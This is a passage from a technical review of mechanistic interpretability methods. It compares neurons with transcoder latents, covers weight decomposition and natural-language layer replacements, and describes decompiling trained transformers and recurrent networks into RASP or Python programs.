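Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_up. If g and u are their dot products with the input, the neuron's activation is σ(g)·u, where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. This can be positive or negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is close to gu. A small change in the input then affects it most along

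u·w_gate + g·w_up.

If g and u are similar in magnitude, this direction is close to w_up + w_gate when u is positive and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Each of the two units therefore has one main reading direction, as a latent does. Each also has one writing direction, because the neuron has one set of output weights.

They first compared how well neurons and transcoders work as replacements. For every token, they kept only the neurons with the largest activations in each layer, usually 32 to 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. Ameisen and colleagues had found that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on every measure, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a correction for each layer,

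ŷ = Wy + b,

where y is the pruned layer's output. With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but they still reconstructed the layer's output less well. Letting the correction also use the layer's input improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture helps to rebuild activations without mattering for the model's behaviour.

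The neurons' correction was trained for low KL divergence as well as good reconstruction, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. Some of the neurons' lead may come from this extra training, so a fairer test would give the transcoders the same correction. The correction also changes the units, because multiplying the output by W gives every neuron a new writing direction. The replacement therefore keeps the original neurons' inputs but not exactly their outputs.

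Next, they looked for transcoder latents whose reading and writing directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the later half of each model, these latents made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary but 14% to 59% of the active latents, exceeding half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. The match is not exact, however. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical matching latent was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the neuron's contexts.

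Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoders' Jacobians with the layers' own to test whether the latents do what the layer does. Each active latent adds one term to a transcoder's Jacobian, so they could also measure groups of latents separately. In later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron-matching latents accounted for nearly all of the agreement with the layer's Jacobian. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity with the layer's Jacobian was about 0.3 for all the active latents, about the same for the neuron-matching ones alone, and about 0.05 for the rest. Pruned neurons without correction usually scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

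A latent that combines several neurons can score as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons, provided the latent combines their inputs and outputs in the same way. Suppose that n neurons contribute equally and that their directions are perpendicular. A latent that copies one of them has a cosine of 1/√n with the Jacobian, and so does a latent that reads the average of several neurons' reading directions and writes the average of their writing directions. The low scores are therefore real evidence against the other latents, but only for small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the same latents predict the effects of large interventions.

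### Stability between runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. They counted shared latents much as Paulo and Belrose did, with a cutoff of 0.7 for both directions.

| Design and number of latents | Shared between runs | Matching a neuron | Share of shared latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
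| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | At most about 19% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski claim in their abstract that only neuron-matching latents correspond stably to something in the layer. The TopK results partly support this. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared latents, to close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. But with JumpReLU, about 54,000 latents that matched no neuron reappeared in the second run, which Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge and leave for future work. The Jacobian tests used JumpReLU transcoders released by Google. Many of the latents that failed those tests might therefore reappear after retraining, in which case stability would not indicate faithfulness.

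The starting point of training strongly affects which units it finds. In the TopK runs, latents that did not match a neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random start, while those that did match one had moved almost completely away from theirs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the reading directions near those of neurons, 92% of latents ended with a reading direction whose cosine with a neuron's was above 0.5, compared with 11% from random starts. Training reached about the same loss either way, so two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer about equally well from largely different units.

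The other latents still have some use. Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had latents for many common word pairs, such as "social security". The researchers chose the best latent for each of 1,500 pairs, and the example that activated it most strongly contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. The best neuron's top example never did. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things, and some latents combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents each of these concepts as a single unit.

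Neurons seem to be the right level for arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the contributions of the latents matching those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Ablating the other latents that wrote to the same part of the output had no strong effect.

They also took a preliminary look at two CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. These correlations are consistent with shortcuts but don't establish them, because a latent can be faithful without resembling a neuron, and a latent that stands for a chain of similar neurons would also write to several layers.

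### A language model rebuilt from pieces of its weights

Replacements built from neurons or transcoders leave out attention. Bushnaq and colleagues included it when they decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were labelled as needed at any one token. They did not decompose the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

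The remainder of each matrix, Δ, could do most of the computing instead of the pieces. To prevent this, the training penalises the size of Δ and always labels it as not needed, so the output must stay right whether Δ is fully present, partly present or absent.

Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the model without Δ and with various pieces switched on:

| Pieces running at each token | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
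|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The lower rows test whether the method has identified the pieces that matter. Under random masking, a piece labelled as entirely unneeded still runs at half strength on average. Removing all such pieces raises the loss from 2.84 to 2.94, so together they still contribute. The geometric average probability of the correct token over the text is about 21% lower at a loss of 2.94 than at 2.71.

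This compares well with the sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, which recovered 10% of the compute after replacing activations at only one layer. But GPT-4 is far larger, and a small model's computation is easier to explain with a few hundred pieces per token.

A stricter test uses the same kind of search for damaging ablations as training does. An optimiser adjusts the strengths of the unneeded pieces step by step to find one setting that does damage across a whole batch of texts.

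| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense. After 160, the divergence was far higher than that of a model with no information. Such a model would give each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. A value of 25 means that the damaged model gave very low probabilities to tokens that were likely under the original.

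Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to that much optimisation, but they doubt that complete robustness is the right goal. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each shift the score of some token by 0.001, half of them up and half down. With random strengths, the shifts nearly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.03. An optimiser that keeps only the upward half produces a shift of 5. Failure under extreme optimisation can therefore come from a vast number of negligible effects rather than from a mechanism the method missed. The tests do not show how much of the damage arose this way.

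The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active units, the decomposition's pieces raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under all three ways of counting units. This was partly because the decomposition is trained to preserve the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When every method was trained on the same objective, the decomposition was no longer better in every comparison. It still did better on tests that differed from its training, whereas the transcoders overfitted to their training.

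Because the pieces are parts of the actual weights, researchers can use them to explain attention patterns and to edit the model. In one attention layer, a piece that reacts to certain forms of verbs such as "is" works with another piece to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. The pieces in these layers usually span several heads, so studying one head at a time would split them. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

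### Running a layer from written descriptions

In all of these replacements, the units are vectors of numbers, and people add the descriptions afterwards. A stronger test of the descriptions is to run the model from them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*. Its researchers replaced a single MLP in a large language model in four steps:

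1. Train a transcoder to approximate the MLP.
2. Have an automated pipeline write a short explanation of each latent.
3. Give another language model the explanation and the surrounding text, and have it predict how active the latent is.
4. Feed these predictions, in place of the latents' real activations, into the transcoder's second layer, and run the rest of the model.

Using the written explanations raised the loss by an amount statistically similar to setting the transcoder's output to zero. This happened even though the run with the explanations also used the transcoder's writing directions, every other layer of the model and a second language model to interpret the text. A second experiment, with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer, gave similar results.

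The descriptions may still be accurate enough to score well when latents are tested one by one, even though they fail when the latents are run together. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, 50 of them active at a token, and the simulator finds all 50 and makes a mistake on only 0.1% of the others. It then activates about 100 latents wrongly, twice as many as it activates rightly. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, the same descriptions would score 99.95%. The researchers conclude that more detailed explanations are needed.

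Later work recovers much more of an activation from text. Šekrst and Geld describe a natural language autoencoder as two adapted copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a few short descriptive phrases, and the other turns the phrases back into an activation. Versions for three Claude models recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in activations at a single layer about two thirds of the way through each network.

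But the two copies train together, and their training rewards any text that lets the second copy rebuild the activation, even if the text is false. If the first copy wrote "angry" for every calm user and "calm" for every angry one, the second could learn the reversed code and rebuild the activations just as well. To make such a code less likely, both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the first copy's writing close to that style, but neither safeguard tests what the activation does in the model.

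Interventions provide part of that check. In one experiment, the description of an activation at a line break in a poem mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", turned both versions of the description into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The description had captured something that affects the next line, but the model's original layers still did all the computation that turned it into a rhyme.

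## Rewriting trained networks as programs

A program that runs by itself uses nothing from the target model, which is why it came last in the earlier ranking of runs, but its steps still need to be checked against the network's.

### A language with a transformer's operations

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Researchers have used it to study which tasks transformers can learn. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from a trained transformer and recover a program from it. Their dialect, D-RASP, has four main operations:

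| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| select | Attention scores | Scores how strongly each position draws on each earlier one |
| aggregate | Attention | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores |
| element_wise_op | MLP | Applies a function at each position separately |
| project | Output step | Turns a variable into a score for each possible next token |

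Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token, and `pos` records the position the same way.

The program extracted from a model that finds the most frequent character in a string has three lines. Suppose that the string is "bab", with a start marker before it and a separator after it:

| Line | Result at the separator |
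|---|---|
| `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | b has a share of 0.4; a and the two markers have 0.2 each |
| `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))` | Each token's score rises with its share |
| `prediction = softmax(logits1)` | b is the most likely answer |

The empty brackets mean that there are no attention scores, so the average gives every position the same weight.

A second program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. Its first step stores the previous token at every position:

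| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The model has copied 14 and 23 and must write the next number. The program finds the position whose previous token is 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. Earlier researchers found the same two-step arrangement in language models and called it an induction head.

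### An exact but enormous program

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer as a program. Let t and p be the values of `token` and `pos` at a position, and let E and P be the matrices that turn them into vectors. The residual stream starts as Et + Pp, so a head in the first layer scores how strongly position i draws on position j by computing

(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a select operation. One of them is tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The head's arbitrary coordinates have dropped out of the product QᵀK.

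The head then averages the tokens and the positions separately, which produces two new variables. Heads in the next layer can read these as well as the original two, so the number of variables multiplies with every layer. A model with one layer and four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues prove that this program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer if each normalisation step divides by a constant. In a real model the divisor depends on the input, so they train constants to replace it. Unlike the frozen divisors in a local replacement model, these constants are the same for every input.

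### Cutting the program down

An exact program with 16 million lines explains the model no better than its weights do. To shrink it, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection and train all the gates together. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. The loss is the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the number of open gates. The full program would be too large to write out, so they first prune connections between components, then paths through several components, and finally the separate terms of the attention scores. The programs for both most-frequent-character models, one with 56 lines and the other with 16 million, shrink to three lines.

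They then try to make the remaining numbers readable:

1. They split each MLP that reads several variables into smaller ones that read one variable each, and retrain these to preserve the model's output.
2. They try replacing each MLP with a function from a library, such as one that sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. A fitted matrix translates the result into the MLP's original output. The replacement stays if the program still matches the model on at least 90% of inputs.
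3. They try replacing each table of attention or output scores with a simple pattern, such as a diagonal matrix, which makes a token attend to copies of itself.
4. They push the entries of the remaining tables towards zero and whole numbers.

The library covers 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. People have to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs. For example, the sorting program still contains a learned function. The researchers interpreted it by feeding it 12 inputs and seeing that it usually picked out the largest entry. Such a program runs without the target model's activations, but parts of it are still small neural networks.

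The fourth step also trains the tables on the task itself, so it could improve the program's answers in ways unrelated to the original model. The researchers limit this by stopping if agreement with the model drops too far.

### Models that handle longer inputs

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For the languages, the model had to list every symbol that could come next. The transformers had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. The researchers trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150, because earlier work had conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on when a short RASP program for the task exists.

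A program matches its model on an input only if the two agree at every position that counts. The researchers call a decompilation successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. If an output has 50 tokens and errors are independent, that requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens. For each task, the table shows the results for the model that did best on longer inputs.

| Tasks | Decompiled, if the model handled longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
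|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Among the models that they decompiled, the finished programs matched on an average of 95% of inputs.

One program checks brackets nested up to four deep and shows how a model can handle longer inputs. It averages over the text so far, but avoids the dilution that caused errors in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit on long lists. The program subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets, then compares the result with four times the share of the start marker. Because the marker appears exactly once, its share shrinks at the same rate as a single bracket's as the text grows, so the comparison stays correct at any length.

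The link between decompilation and success on longer inputs is partly a result of the test's design. Each program had to match its model on lengths up to 150, including lengths at which some models gave wrong answers, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce irregular mistakes. To check this, the researchers took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three could now be decompiled, but the other three still had a match near zero once their normalisation steps used constants, so the test's design explains only some of the failures.

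Failure to decompile a model doesn't prove that it lacks a simple algorithm either. The model for brackets nested up to three deep scored 100% at every length, but the researchers could not decompile it because its normalisation steps did not work with constant divisors. They succeeded with the models for depths of two, four and twelve.

They also trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

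| Task | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit, three strings interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
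| Copying, no repeated pairs of neighbours | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Models that can be decompiled usually also pass the 90% accuracy mark on longer inputs, and vice versa, but there are exceptions. At least three models were decompiled even though they missed the mark, and at least three others passed it but could not be decompiled.

### Program variables and the network's units

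The exact program corresponds closely to the network. Multiplying each variable by a known matrix and adding the results gives the residual stream at every layer, so each variable represents what one path through the network contributes to that stream.

This correspondence weakens as the program becomes easier to read. The copying model has 64 dimensions, but its program's token variables have more than 150 entries. In the exact program, every attention table passes through those 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. Replacing a table with a diagonal matrix removes this limit, and the program can then distinguish all the tokens more sharply than the network can.

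The finished program also leaves out where the computation happens. The ten models for the most-frequent-character task had seven different pruned graphs but the same program, because the program does not record which head does the averaging. This makes it a good summary of the algorithm, but anyone editing the model would also need the graph.

The short program may also describe only the pruned model, as with the circuits that Drori found but the full models did not use. The learned constants give the search another way to improve the pruned model's answers. Repeated pruning of the same model was fairly stable. For 17 of 21 models, every successful run gave a graph that contained the published one or was contained in it, but runs that use the same method can repeat the same mistake.

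Intervening inside the original copying model would give better evidence. Researchers could swap the first head's output at the position of 6 with its output at the position of 9. According to the program, the position of 9 would then hold 23 as its previous token, so the model should write 9 after 23 instead of 6. The match accuracy cannot replace this test because it compares only final answers. For the four-head models that find the most frequent character, researchers could delete the head that the pruned graph uses. If the answers stayed the same, other heads must be able to perform the same function, and the program would have left them out.

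### Recurrent networks turned into Python

An earlier method, MIPS, extracted programs from recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write such a network as

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, h the hidden state, y the output, and f and g are small MLPs. MIPS works in four steps:

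1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights by changes of basis and similar adjustments, then round weights within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.
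4. Find short formulas that reproduce those rules, and put them into a Python loop.

In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which two bits, a and b, can label. MIPS found a program that adds column by column in the usual way, with a as the output digit and b as the carry. If c and d are the next digits to add, the new output is b XOR c XOR d, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of b, c and d are 1.

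MIPS was tested on 62 tasks, chosen only from those that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly. For 32 of them, it produced a Python program that also had 100% accuracy. Some of the failures occurred because noise put wrong numbers into the table of rules. Others occurred because the network stored a continuous quantity and had no fixed list of states. This second kind of failure happened on tasks that require finding the most frequent number, which are easy to express in D-RASP because its variables can hold fractions.

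The accuracy score is not evidence that the program works the same way as the network. Both get every test answer right, so any correct program would match the network on the test, whatever method it used. Michaud and colleagues proved that their addition program works for binary numbers of any length, but the network might fail on numbers longer than those they tested.

Step 3 gives the better evidence because the program has to reproduce how one hidden state leads to the next. Its variables therefore correspond to the network's states, though not to the neurons inside f. If an experimenter moved the adder's hidden state from a cluster with carry 0 to one with carry 1 just before the network adds 0 and 0, the next output should change from 0 to 1.

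That test would confirm the states but not the choice of bits. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, all describing the same machine, and MIPS chooses the one that gives the shortest program. The geometry provides some independent support for this choice, because the four clusters form a parallelogram. Adding one fixed vector flips the carry and adding another flips the output digit, each without changing the other bit. Only eight of the 24 labelings have a fixed vector for each bit, and those eight differ only in which bit comes first and which value of each bit is called 1.

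Sometimes nothing in the network favours a readable set of variables over an unreadable one. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without the simplifying step produced a program with lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. With that step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs are correct. The memory here is linear, so one program's variables are the other's in different coordinates.

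Later researchers have mostly tried to extract programs from transformers. In 2024, two groups worked on recovering RASP programs from transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from such programs, so the original programs were known. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extract programs from the Discrete Transformer, a model designed to make this possible. Huang and colleagues extract them from ordinary transformers with standard training, which is a harder test, although their models are tiny and each learned only one task. They doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, but suggest that one might contain short programs for particular tasks.

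### When two programs are the same mechanism

Extracted programs can differ in ways that may not matter. For example, the bracket programs for depths two and twelve weight opening and closing brackets unequally, while the one for depth four weights them equally. Requiring identical code for two programs to count as the same mechanism would be too strict, but requiring only identical outputs would mean that networks A and B have the same mechanism.

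Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A linear map turns one hidden layer into the other, but A and B still differ by this standard because only B's account lets the second hidden unit take any value.

The same reasoning applies to two programs that Huang and colleagues extracted for copying strings with no repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. One uses an MLP to store combinations of three tokens, and the other uses only attention. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with constants should stop a network from copying if it runs the first program, but not if it runs the second.

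Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its answers. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and check whether a model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. If they make n comparisons from each side, and the model's own variant is at least as close in s of the 2n comparisons, then

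congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variant always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If it wins half the time, s is n and congruity is 1, because the two models are indistinguishable in this comparison.

To test the measure, they wrote six transformers in RASP that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They compared 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same interpretation. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The measure therefore detected a difference in algorithm between models that gave almost the same answers.

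On pretrained models, Sun and Toneva used a task that asks who received something in a sentence with two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's general next-token prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its circuit for identifying parts of speech, slightly higher than the average among the four sorting methods.

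The answer also depends on how detailed the interpretations are. Sun and Toneva prove, under several assumptions, that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms.

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ. "Adds two numbers" covers both A and B, so its κ is large and similar activations are weak evidence that two mechanisms match. "Stores x1 and x2 separately, then adds them" covers A but not B, so its κ is smaller and the same similarity is stronger evidence.
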